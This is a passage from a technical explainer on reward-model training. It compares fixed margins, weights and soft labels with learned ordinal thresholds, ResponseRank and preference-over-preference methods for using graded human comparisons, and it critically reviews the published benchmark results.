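The 0-to-100 scale worked like one with at most ten levels, because the judges mostly gave multiples of five. It still left fewer ties to break at random. When the researchers trained small models on the selected responses, they found no reliable difference between the formats, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest one.

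Separate ratings may also be harder to distort. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) rewrote the losing response in a pair to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering. This changed the preference in about 35 per cent of direct comparisons but only 9 per cent of separate ratings from 1 to 7. When two responses followed the instructions equally well, judges gave them the same rating 85 to 93 per cent of the time but declared a tie in at most 7 per cent of direct comparisons. Separate ratings resist distortion partly because they are less sensitive, so they may also fail to register small improvements.

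Separate scores and direct comparisons can also contradict each other. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found in *TrustJudge* that the two conflicted in 23.3 per cent of pairs judged by a larger Llama model, including cases where one gave a tie and the other a winner. The rate fell to 14.9 per cent when scores on a finer scale were weighted by their probabilities and averaged, and the comparisons combined both orders of each pair.

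The range of a scale can affect how closely AI judges agree with people. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six AI models score 150 items on three scales, with fractions allowed. The students' and models' average scores agreed best on the 0 to 5 scale and worst on the 0 to 10 scale. The number of available grades can't explain the difference, since fractions made every scale equally fine in principle. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that when AI judges score several qualities at once, the order in which the instructions list them also affects the scores. This effect was statistically significant in 58 of 60 tests, so swapping the answers doesn't remove every effect of order.

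## Giving each grade a fixed number in training

Grades are noisy, but people agree about the winner more often when one of them has called the difference large. For a reward model to learn from the grades, a developer has to include them in the training formula. The simplest way is to choose a number for each grade in advance.

The usual formula ignores the grade. For each pair, the reward difference *d* is the reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one. The loss, which measures how badly the scores fit the judgement, is

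−log σ(*d*), where σ(*d*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

Here σ(*d*) is the Bradley–Terry probability that people prefer the chosen response, and the logarithm is natural. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.31 when the chosen response scores 1 point higher, and 0.05 when it scores 3 points higher. If the rejected response scores 1 point higher, the loss is 1.31. Training changes the reward model to lower the average loss over all pairs. The formula doesn't include the grade, so grades of 1 and 3 on the eight-point scale have the same effect on training.

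### Margins, weights and soft labels

For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin *m* from the reward difference, with a larger margin for a stronger grade:

−log σ(*d* − *m*)

With a margin of 3, a lead of 3 has the same loss as no lead at all would have in the usual formula.

In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues instead multiplied the whole loss by a weight *w*:

−*w* log σ(*d*)

A weight of 3 has the same effect on the total loss as including the pair three times.

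The third method uses a soft label. The usual loss treats the chosen response as the certain winner, whereas a soft label *p* gives it only a probability of being the better one:

−*p* log σ(*d*) − (1 − *p*) log σ(−*d*)

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) credit this method to a 2024 Apple report on the language models behind Apple Intelligence. The soft labels below are example values from their paper, *Beyond Binary Preferences*.

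| Grade | Meta's large margins | Meta's small margins | Weights | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly (or much) better | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Better | 2 | 2/3 | 2 | 0.85 |
| Slightly better | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 0 | | 0.65 |

Suppose an annotator gives a pair the strongest grade. With a margin of 3, a weight of 3 and a soft label of 0.95, the losses are as follows.

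| Reward difference | Plain loss | Margin loss | Weighted loss | Soft-label loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 | 2.90 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.26 |

For example, the soft-label loss at a difference of 1 is 95 per cent of 0.31 plus 5 per cent of 1.31, where 1.31 is the loss if the other response were the winner.

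Wang and colleagues object that the margin loss is 2.13 at a difference of 1, even though the reward model has ranked the pair correctly. That is higher than the plain loss for getting the pair wrong by the same amount, and they argue that it could push the model away from correct predictions. But training depends on how quickly the loss falls as *d* grows, not on how large it is. Raising *d* from 1 to 1.1 lowers the margin loss by 0.088 and the weighted loss by 0.078, so the two methods push the scores apart about equally hard. The margin loss never pushes a pair in the wrong direction, so it can do harm only if widening the gap for one pair worsens the model's scores for other pairs.

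The two methods differ more at other points. When the chosen response already leads by 3, increasing its lead by 0.1 lowers the margin loss by 0.049 but the weighted loss by only 0.014. When it trails by 3, the same 0.1 improvement lowers the margin loss by 0.10 and the weighted loss by 0.29. A margin therefore keeps widening gaps that are already large, while a weight has most of its effect on pairs that the model ranks wrongly.

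A soft label sets a finite target for *d*. The loss is lowest when *d* equals ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which is 2.94 for a label of 0.95 and 0.62 for a label of 0.65. If *d* is above the target, training brings the scores closer together. A *d* of 1 is therefore too small for a pair with the strongest grade and too large for a pair with the weakest. The target of 2.94 is close to Meta's largest margin, but the margin loss still pushes the scores apart when *d* is 3.

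The methods also give different results when people disagree. Suppose 100 people compare the same two responses, and 73 call A much better while 27 call B much better. The plain loss is lowest when A leads by 1.0. Weights of 3 leave that lead unchanged, because they multiply both sides' judgements by three. Soft labels of 0.95 reduce it slightly, to 0.9, and margins of 3 increase it to 3.5. If the 27 had called B only slightly better, their judgements would have a weight of 1 instead of 3, and the weighted loss would be lowest at a lead of 2.1.

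### Pairs with no winner

The three methods also treat a grade of "equal" differently. A margin of 0 gives the plain loss, which still requires a winner and pushes its score up. A weight of 0 removes the pair from training. A soft label of 0.5 trains the model to score the two responses equally. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.81 when either response leads by 1 and 1.55 when either leads by 3. A developer can get the same result as the soft label without changing the formula by entering the pair twice, once with each response as the winner, and giving each entry half the usual weight.

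Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, tested whether ties are worth including. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Instead of a reward score, it uses the logarithm of how many times more likely the model is to write a response than it was before training.

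For the translation experiments, the researchers had a model translate each sentence 32 times and scored the results automatically. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair. The two with the closest scores formed a tied pair, in which the one with the slightly higher score counted as the winner. In an experiment on summaries, they used a DPO model to identify the ties.

Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO training, as if each had a real winner, made the translations and summaries worse. Chen and colleagues then replaced the Bradley–Terry model with the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models, which give ties their own probability. The ties no longer lowered quality, and the trained models stayed closer to the original model than those trained on clear pairs alone.

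In the Rao–Kupper version, Chen and colleagues assumed that two equally good responses tie half the time, which puts the threshold for a win at ln 3, or about 1.10. The loss for a win is therefore −log σ(*d* − 1.10), which is a margin loss with a margin of 1.10 for every win. The margin makes a win for either response less probable, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. Meta's loss has the same form but doesn't assign the remaining probability to any outcome.

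Leaving out ties can also make a model often strongly favour one of two nearly equal translations. In one setting, DPO trained only on clear pairs gave tied translations reward differences with a standard deviation of 13.2, compared with 1.3 for the Rao–Kupper version trained with the ties included. The share of ties the model recognised rose from 33 to 72 per cent, but its accuracy on clear pairs fell from 87 to 75 per cent. These ties came from automatic scores, and ties that people report may be less consistent.

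Many developers at the time discarded close pairs. Meta, for example, filtered out pairs with similar responses before training its reward model, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

### Whether the grades improve training

Meta tested its margins on a reward model for helpfulness. The table shows how often the model picked the same response as the annotator.

| Annotator's grade | No margin | Small margins | Large margins |
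|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| Average | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

The margins helped most on pairs with a clear difference. Meta concluded that large margins made the model worse on similar responses, but the evidence is weak. Accuracy on those pairs was only 0.2 points lower than with no margin and 0.7 points lower than with small margins, and Meta gave no uncertainty estimates.

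Meta considered the clearest pairs the most important for improving the chatbot. But these became rarer as the chatbot improved, because annotators increasingly had to choose between two good responses. The margins, especially large ones, also pushed the reward scores towards two extremes. This fits the earlier example, in which a margin of 3 turned a lead of 1.0 into 3.5. Meta warned that this could affect reinforcement learning, which can be sensitive to how the rewards are distributed.

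Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less as the amount of data grew. This is probably because enough binary choices also show how much better one response is than another, since a reward model can combine the choices people made about similar pairs.

Other tests of margins also found small gains. Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, had GPT-4 sort some of Anthropic's comparisons into four grades. Training with margins based on these grades raised accuracy from 64.3 to 65.6 per cent on the graded comparisons, and from 60.8 to 61.7 per cent on Anthropic's test set. Two Llama chat models scored about 72 per cent on that test set, so margins probably matter much less than the choice of model.

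*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) calculated preference strength instead of asking annotators for it. On pairs with strong preferences, margins alone improved results only slightly, because the differences were already large. Soft labels kept the model from fitting these pairs too quickly, and combining soft labels with margins worked particularly well. One way to combine the two is to apply the soft label to *d* − *m*. The target for *d* is then the margin plus the soft label's usual target, so a margin of 3 and a label of 0.95 give 3 + 2.94 = 5.94.

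Wang and colleagues compared margins and weights directly, starting from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and training on 6,766 pairs. They also trained a regression model, which predicts the helpfulness rating of a single response instead of learning from comparisons. They scored the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model picks the better of two responses.

| Training method | Score, starting from the Llama model | Score, starting from the regression model |
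|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin loss | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Weighted loss | 92.7 | 93.7 |
| Regression on ratings | 93.0 | |

The weighted loss did better than the plain and margin losses in both columns. The regression model did about as well as the best comparison model when both started from the Llama model, so the format of the data mattered less than whether training used the strength of the judgements. Ratings and comparisons also seem to contain somewhat different information, since weighted training on the comparisons raised the regression model's score from 93.0 to 93.7, while using pairs derived from the ratings instead gave 92.9.

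The plain and margin losses tied at 91.5 because large differences between them cancelled out. The margin loss scored 4.1 points higher on safety, 3.1 points lower on reasoning, and 1.8 points lower on choosing between a good response and a great one. The last result weakly supports Meta's concern about similar responses.

These comparisons aren't precise. If every task counted equally, a score near 92 would have a standard error of about half a point. Wang and colleagues also used RewardBench itself to choose the best of several saved versions of each model, which makes all the scores somewhat too high. How they cleaned the data mattered about as much as the loss. The best score fell from 93.7 to 92.7 when they kept the pairs on which annotators disagreed widely, and to 92.3 when they also used every annotator's grade instead of the three most similar.

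Afsharrad and colleagues later tested all three methods on smaller models. Their scores on RewardBench, as percentages, show no consistent winner.

| Training data | Starting model | Margin | Weight | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Llama-3.1-8B | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 |
| HelpSteer2 | Mistral-7B | 74.9 | 80.0 | 69.4 |
| HelpSteer2 | Zephyr-7B | 76.8 | 78.1 | 80.7 |
| HelpSteer3 | Llama-3.1-8B | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 |
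| HelpSteer3 | Mistral-7B | 72.7 | 75.6 | 69.9 |
| HelpSteer3 | Zephyr-7B | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 |

On a second benchmark, RM-Bench, margins did best in three of the six cases, weights in two and soft labels in one. Afsharrad and colleagues mainly wanted to compare these methods with one that learns thresholds from the data. They left the plain loss, which ignores the grades, out of this test, so the results can't show whether any of the fixed numbers were better than it.

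A better reward model is useful only if it leads to a better chatbot, and the evidence that fixed numbers improve chatbots is weaker. Wang and colleagues trained language models with plain, margin and weighted versions of DPO. On a benchmark of difficult requests, the models scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with margins of error of nearly 3 points. The results on two other benchmarks were also close. These differences are too small to rank the three versions, though Wang and colleagues call the weighted one the best.

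*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* also compares DPO with and without fixed margins, using a separate reward model as the judge. With a one-billion-parameter model, the margin version won 50.5 per cent of comparisons on one set of prompts and 50.6 per cent on another, which is no detectable gain. With an eight-billion-parameter model, it won 58.1 and 54.8 per cent. The confidence intervals for the larger model exclude 50 per cent, but they don't account for variation between training runs.

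Fixed margins cause a problem in DPO because the implicit reward is a sum over all the words in a response, so a gap of 3 may be easier to reach with long responses than with short ones. When the researchers divided each response's reward by its length and kept the fixed margins, the larger model won 62.0 and 56.6 per cent of comparisons with plain DPO. SimPO, a method that also adjusts for length but doesn't use the grades, won 61.0 and 58.9 per cent. On this evidence, adjusting for length may matter at least as much as using the grades.

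Lambert reports that most developers still reduce graded comparisons to a chosen and a rejected response. This is a reasonable default when data is plentiful, because the gains from fixed numbers have been small and uneven. If a developer has only a few thousand carefully graded pairs, the weighted loss seems worth trying, because it is simple and did well in the most direct comparison.

### Choosing the numbers

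The main objection to all three methods is that the numbers are arbitrary. Afsharrad and colleagues point out that none of them includes a model of how people assign grades. There is no obvious reason why "much better" should count three times as much as "slightly better" rather than twice or five times.

Meta's large margins and the soft labels both seem natural, but they imply different distances between the same grades. The margins rise in equal steps of 1. The soft labels rise in equal steps of 0.10, but their targets are 0.62, 1.10, 1.73 and 2.94, so the highest step between targets is about 2.5 times as large as the lowest.

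Developers also have to choose the numbers again whenever the response options change. Suppose a developer replaces Meta's four grades with two, "clearly better" and "slightly better". Annotators will split the pairs they would have called "better" between the two, so neither new grade matches an old one. Even if the words stay the same, new annotators may use them differently, as seems to have happened with the contractors for HelpSteer3-Preference.

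If a soft label of 0.95 is the probability that another judge would choose the same response, a developer can check it against repeated judgements. The repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* imply soft labels of only 0.74 for "much better" and 0.59 for "slightly better", with targets of 1.04 and 0.35. The sample was small, but a label of 0.95 looks too confident for data of that kind, especially since the same person repeated each comparison and different people would probably agree less often. Margins and weights can't be checked this way because they aren't probabilities of agreement, so the developer has to train with several sets of numbers and compare the results.

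## Learning from the data what each grade means

A developer can estimate during training how large a reward difference each grade stands for, instead of choosing a number for each grade in advance. Afsharrad and colleagues do this by applying the threshold model for survey answers, also known as ordinal regression, to reward models.

### Thresholds on the reward difference

The underlying judgement is now the reward difference *d* (A's score minus B's), and the thresholds divide the values of *d* into one range per grade. Training adjusts the thresholds and the reward model together to make the grades people gave as probable as possible.

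The eight-point scale from the bread example has seven thresholds, and the middle one belongs at zero because the scale has no tie. Suppose the other six are at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, and A leads by 1.

| Position | Meaning | Range | Chance when *d* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | B much better | Below −3 | 0.02 |
| 7 | B better | −3 to −1.5 | 0.06 |
| 6 | B slightly better | −1.5 to −0.5 | 0.11 |
| 5 | B barely better | −0.5 to 0 | 0.09 |
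| 4 | A barely better | 0 to 0.5 | 0.11 |
| 3 | A slightly better | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.24 |
| 2 | A better | 1.5 to 3 | 0.26 |
| 1 | A much better | Above 3 | 0.12 |

The chance of a 3, for example, is σ(1.5 − 1) − σ(0.5 − 1) = 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24.

The four chances on A's side add up to 0.73, the Bradley–Terry probability for a lead of 1. The two probabilities always match because A's side is everything above the middle threshold, 0, so its chance is 1 − σ(0 − *d*) = σ(*d*) wherever the other six thresholds are. The model therefore keeps the Bradley–Terry prediction of the winner and adds a prediction of the grade. HelpSteer's merged grades run from −3 to 3 and include 0, so the model for them has six thresholds and a range around zero for ties, as in the Rao–Kupper model.

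The loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability of the grade it received. When *d* is 1, the loss is 1.41 for a grade of 3, 2.13 for a grade of 1 and 4.02 for a grade of 8. For any grade between two thresholds, the loss is lowest when *d* is halfway between them, so the target for *d* is 1 for a grade of 3 and 2.25 for a grade of 2. These targets move with the thresholds, while the developer chooses the targets set by soft labels. The two extreme grades have no target because their ranges have no outer limit.

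Afsharrad and colleagues also tried an "all-threshold" loss, which treats every threshold as a separate yes-or-no question about whether *d* should be above it and adds up the penalties. With either loss, the developer needs the thresholds only during training, and the finished reward model still gives each response a single score.

### Why the thresholds need a limit

Training can improve the fit by multiplying every score and threshold by the same number, although the order of the responses stays the same and the model has learned nothing about them. In the table, a grade of 3 has a chance of 0.24 when *d* is 1. If every score and threshold doubles, *d* becomes 2, the range for a 3 runs from 1 to 3, and the chance rises to 0.46. If they are all ten times as large, it rises to 0.99.

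Afsharrad and colleagues prove that once every training pair is in the right range, stretching keeps lowering the loss towards zero, so no solution is best. This is rarely a problem in surveys, where people in the same group give different answers and stretching increases the loss from wrong predictions. But a reward model has billions of adjustable numbers and is usually trained on only one grade for each pair, so it can come much closer to fitting every grade.

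They address this with regularisation, adding a penalty to the loss equal to a constant, λ, times the sum of the squared thresholds. Without it, the thresholds and scores of a Llama model trained on HelpSteer3 kept growing. The thresholds soon settled with λ at 1 but moved in sudden jumps with λ at 0.1, and the researchers avoided versions of the model saved during a jump.

The best values of λ were between 0.1 and 5, depending on the model and dataset. With ordinal regression, the developer therefore still has to choose a number by hand, but only one for the whole scale instead of one for every grade.

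### How well learned thresholds work

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three base models on each of two datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and tested them on two benchmarks. The table averages their published scores over the six combinations of model and dataset. "Symmetric" thresholds have to be mirror images around zero, and "asymmetric" ones do not.

| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Times best, out of 12 |
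|---|---|---|---|
| Margins | 75.4 | 62.8 | 1 |
| Weights | 76.8 | 62.0 | 2 |
| Soft labels | 73.8 | 59.9 | 1 |
| Symmetric thresholds | 78.5 | 63.8 | 7 |
| Asymmetric thresholds | 75.1 | 60.1 | 0 |
| All-threshold loss, asymmetric | 75.3 | 60.7 | 1 |

Symmetric thresholds did best overall, but methods with fixed numbers won in four of the twelve cases. If a developer could pick the best fixed method for each case in advance, the average advantage of symmetric thresholds would shrink to about 0.2 points on either benchmark. Nobody knows beforehand which fixed method will win, so the more consistent results of learned thresholds are an advantage. However, the researchers trained each version only once, so some of these differences may be luck.

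They also compared symmetric thresholds with the plain loss, which ignores the grades, using the Llama model and HelpSteer2. With the thresholds, errors on RewardBench fell from 433 to 282. This suggests the grades helped, but margins or weights might have achieved much of the same reduction. The count is also hard to reconcile with the model's average score of 84.3 per cent, which would mean about 470 errors if all 2,985 tasks counted equally.

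When the models ranked a pair wrongly, the average gap between the two scores fell from 3.83 to 0.50. Afsharrad and colleagues take this as a sign that the new model errs mostly on close pairs. That may be true, but the penalty on the thresholds also keeps all the scores small. Halving every score would halve the size of the errors without correcting any of them, so a fair comparison would divide the errors by the typical gap between scores.

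To test how much the exact grade matters, the researchers also moved training grades one step up or down at random. RewardBench scores were 84.3 per cent with the original data and 82.8, 82.9, 80.8 and 84.6 per cent with a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the grades moved. The researchers say the learned thresholds absorbed the errors. A simpler explanation is that the benchmark checks only which response scores higher, and a shift of one step never turned a preference for one response into a preference for the other. It could only turn a slight preference into a tie, or a tie into a slight preference. The four scores also show no pattern, which suggests that a single run can easily be off by a couple of points.

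### Predicting the grade itself

A reward model with thresholds can predict both the winner and the grade. Afsharrad and colleagues report that the symmetric version predicted the exact grade about 55 per cent of the time on validation data and 29.7 per cent on a test set. These figures come from different datasets, so the gap alone does not show that performance collapsed between validation and testing.

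| Dataset | Exact grade, training pairs | Exact grade, new pairs | Within one step, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | About 85% | About 55% | About 85% |
| HelpSteer2 | 60.2% | 29.7% | 72.5% |

On both datasets, accuracy was about 30 points lower on new pairs than on training pairs. HelpSteer3 seems easier to predict, perhaps because it has over four times as many pairs. Many of its grades also cluster at −2 and 2, so a model that predicts the winner correctly has a good chance of getting the strength right too.

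An accuracy of 29.7 per cent is only modestly better than always predicting 0, which would be right about 22 per cent of the time because that share of HelpSteer2's merged grades is 0.

Afsharrad and colleagues also added thresholds to reward models they had already trained with margins, weights or soft labels. These models predicted the exact grade for only 11 to 16 per cent of the test pairs, which is worse than always predicting 0. The researchers conclude that a model has to learn its thresholds and scores together. But they fitted the added thresholds to the pairs the models had trained on, where the reward differences were probably unlike those on new pairs. Fitting the thresholds to new pairs would be a fairer test.

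The accuracy also depends on how the researcher turns a reward difference into a grade. The grade whose range contains *d* is not always the most probable grade, though Afsharrad and colleagues treat the two as equivalent. In the eight-point example, a *d* of 1 is in the middle of the range for a 3, yet a 2 is slightly more probable because its range is wider.

### Whether people judge symmetrically

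Symmetric thresholds beat asymmetric ones in ten of the twelve comparisons, and Afsharrad and colleagues take this as evidence that people's preferences are symmetric. They prove that if swapping two responses only reverses people's grades, the thresholds must be mirror images. But the proof doesn't work in the other direction, and a constraint can improve a model even when the data don't satisfy it.

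If annotators lean slightly towards whichever response they see first, asymmetric thresholds can reproduce that bias. With all seven thresholds in the example lowered by 0.3, the model would predict that people choose the first of two equally good responses 57 per cent of the time. This would describe the annotators better, but the benchmarks test only the quality of responses, which doesn't depend on their position. A model with symmetric thresholds could therefore score at least as well on the benchmarks, even if people judged asymmetrically.

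Symmetric thresholds probably make training more stable. With asymmetric thresholds, the range for ties can drift away from zero during training, which then pushes equally good responses towards unequal scores. Having three thresholds to estimate instead of six is a less convincing reason to prefer the symmetric version, because thousands of grades should be enough to estimate six numbers.

Researchers could test symmetry directly by checking whether the asymmetric version learns thresholds that are nearly mirror images. They could also show annotators the same pairs in both orders. Until they do, symmetry is a sensible default for training, but it remains an assumption about how people grade.

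### Ranking comparisons by strength

Shared thresholds rely on each grade meaning the same thing for every annotator. ResponseRank, a method by Kaufmann and colleagues, requires only that comparisons can be ranked by strength within a group, such as one annotator's judgements, so a strict annotator's "clearly better" doesn't have to mean the same as a lenient annotator's.

The researcher sorts each group's comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest and adds a marker with a fixed score of 0 at the end. Training then adjusts the reward model to make this ranking as probable as possible under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to longer rankings. The Plackett–Luce model fills the places one at a time. If *d* is the preferred response's lead in a comparison, the chance that the comparison takes the next place is e*ᵈ* divided by the sum of e*ᵈ*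 over everything not yet placed, including the marker, whose *d* is 0.

Suppose one annotator clearly prefers A to B and slightly prefers C to D, and the reward model gives A a lead of 2 and C a lead of 1. The probability of the correct ranking is

e² / (e² + e¹ + 1) × e¹ / (e¹ + 1) = 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49

so the loss is 0.72. If the leads were the other way round, the probability would be 0.22 and the loss 1.53. The plain loss would be 0.44 in both cases, because it ignores which preference was stronger. If a group contains only one comparison, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, so a developer can also include comparisons with no information about strength.

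Kaufmann and colleagues first tested ResponseRank on simulated annotators who answered faster when their preference was stronger but differed in overall speed. In one version with random errors in the choices and times, the reward model picked the better item 80.8 per cent of the time with ResponseRank and 76.9 per cent with the plain loss. When the researchers ranked all the comparisons together instead of within groups, accuracy fell to 71.0 per cent, because a fast annotator's weak preferences looked strong.

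Kaufmann and colleagues then trained a Llama model with eight billion parameters on MultiPref, using one randomly chosen judgement of which response was better in each pair. They compared three ways of ranking the strength of preferences: the annotator's own grade ("clearly" or "slightly" better), the annotator's response time, and the agreement among the pair's four annotators. The scores below are averages over 30 runs.

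| Training method | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 78.4 | 52.6 |
| ResponseRank, random order | 76.3 | 47.7 |
| ResponseRank, response time | 74.0 | 47.2 |
| ResponseRank, stated strength | 79.2 | 53.2 |
| ResponseRank, agreement | 80.0 | 55.6 |

On RewardBench 2, a newer and harder benchmark, agreement raised the score by 3.0 points. Stated strength raised it by only 0.6 points, and chance would produce a difference at least that large about 41 per cent of the time (*p* = 0.414). Response time did no better than a random order, and both did clearly worse than using no information about strength.

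### Why agreement worked better

The agreement score already includes the grades, so agreement and stated strength are not entirely separate measures. A clear preference counts as 1 and a slight one as 0.5, positive for A and negative for B, and the score is the absolute value of the average. If two people clearly prefer A, one slightly prefers A and one slightly prefers B, the score is (1 + 1 + 0.5 − 0.5) / 4 = 0.5. Four slight preferences for A also give 0.5. The method that worked best therefore combined several people's choices and grades.

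Averaging removes much of the noise in one person's judgement and gives more than two levels of strength, so Kaufmann and colleagues could form rankings of 4.6 comparisons on average. Rankings based on stated strength almost never had more than two, and a third of the comparisons could not be paired because annotators chose "slightly better" more often than "clearly better". But agreement still did better than the plain loss when the researchers limited its rankings to two comparisons, so short rankings can't be the whole explanation. The results also changed little when a slight preference counted as 0.25 or 0.75 instead of 0.5. Which side people chose may therefore have mattered more than the strength they stated.

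With agreement, however, the reward model needed about 2.8 times as many judgements in total to match the plain loss, because it needed about 30 per cent fewer pairs but four judgements per pair instead of one. Using agreement therefore saves work only if a developer is already collecting several judgements per pair. Agreement also measures how reliably people can tell which response is better, which is not always the same as how much better it is, as with the two answers about medicine doses.

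The extra judgements don't explain the whole gain. When Kaufmann and colleagues put the same agreement scores into the plain loss as soft labels, the RewardBench 2 score rose by only 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. Ranking the comparisons seems to have made better use of the information.

Response time failed partly because it included more than the decision. MultiPref's annotators also had to judge helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately and give reasons. Longer texts took longer too, with a typical correlation of 0.47 between time and length for the same annotator. The correlation between time and agreement was only −0.08. Response times might work better when people only have to choose, but a developer should check this first. The random order shows that a useless signal does harm, although short rankings limit the damage.

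Stated strength may also have helped more than the benchmarks suggest, since it raised accuracy on new pairs from MultiPref from 70.9 to 73.9 per cent. But much of that gain probably came from preventing the model from fitting the training pairs too closely. The plain loss reached 74.2 per cent when the researchers stopped after two passes through the data instead of three, and even a random order reached 72.2 per cent.

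Kaufmann and colleagues also used ResponseRank to train agents on four simulated control tasks, such as making a robot walk, with the true reward differences as the signal of preference strength. These agents usually did better than agents trained with the plain loss, but with five runs per condition, most of the differences were within the margin of error.

### Asking which preference is stronger

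A developer could also ask about relative strength directly, without using grades. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing an annotator two comparisons and asking which preference is stronger. Suppes and Winet used such judgements of differences to build a numerical scale.

The method uses Meta's margin loss, but sets the margin *m* for the stronger comparison to the model's current score gap between the preferred and rejected responses in the weaker one. Suppose an annotator prefers A over B more strongly than C over D. If the model currently scores C 1 point higher than D, the comparison between A and B gets a margin of 1. If the model wrongly scores D above C, the margin is 0, which gives the plain loss. Margins can take any value from 0 to 10, and they change as the model learns.

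Training treats *m* as a fixed number so that the model can't lower the loss by shrinking or reversing C's lead instead of increasing A's. Chittepu and colleagues also calculate *m* from a copy of the model that changes more slowly, because the margins would otherwise fluctuate too much. They tested the method with DPO instead of a separate reward model.

The model trains only on the stronger comparison in each judgement, so the choice of judgements determines how often it trains on each comparison. In one version, the researchers matched comparisons at random and made twice as many judgements as there were comparisons, so each comparison appears in four judgements on average. The model trains on the strongest comparison about four times, on one of middling strength about twice, and never on the weakest. Random matching therefore gives strong preferences more weight as well as setting margins.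 In the other version, every comparison is the stronger one in two judgements, so all get equal weight.

Chittepu and colleagues got these judgements from AI models rather than people. In their main experiment, they derived them from the scores that AI models had given the responses in the UltraFeedback dataset. In a smaller experiment with 5,000 comparisons, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for the judgements. The table shows results for a Llama model with three billion parameters. Accuracy is how often the model's choice of the better response matched UltraFeedback's, and the win rate is how often a separate reward model rated its answers above those of a model trained with plain DPO.

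| Training method | Accuracy, main experiment | Win rate, main experiment | Accuracy, GPT-4.1 judgements | Win rate, GPT-4.1 judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | | 62.8% | |
| Margin of 1 for every pair | 71.2% | 54.9% | 61.5% | 53.1% |
| Margins from the scores | 71.9% | 61.3% | 61.3% | 56.9% |
| Weights from the scores | 72.1% | 53.7% | 64.0% | 50.7% |
| Learned margins, random matching | 71.1% | 62.4% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
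| Learned margins, equal weight | 80.0% | 57.8% | | |

With random matching, the learned margins did slightly better than margins taken directly from the scores in the main experiment, though the confidence intervals overlap. This is still a good result, because the method used only the order of the score differences, not their sizes. It took twice as many training steps, but none of the other methods reached 62.4 per cent even with a second pass through the data.

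The advantage was larger with GPT-4.1, at 5.3 points. Some of this advantage may come from better labels, since GPT-4.1 judged how strong the preferences were, while the competing margins still came from the UltraFeedback scores. The two sources agreed on which preference was stronger about three quarters of the time. On AlpacaEval 2, a separate test of chatbot answers, the advantage was 0.7 points after adjusting for length, well within the margin of error.

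The equal-weight version's accuracy of 80.0 per cent is misleading. Chittepu and colleagues repeated the training after flipping each judgement of strength with a probability of one half, which removes all information about which preference was stronger. The equal-weight version's accuracy rose slightly, so its gain must come from how often it trains on each comparison, not from the information about strength. With random matching, accuracy and win rate both fell, which suggests that this version does use the judgements.

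People may find these judgements harder than AI models do. An annotator would have to read two requests and four responses to give one answer, and might have to decide whether the difference in quality between two recipes is larger than the difference between two pieces of computer code. A developer who already has graded comparisons can get similar information without collecting new judgements, because whenever the same annotator has called one response "much better" and another "slightly better", the grades show which preference was stronger.
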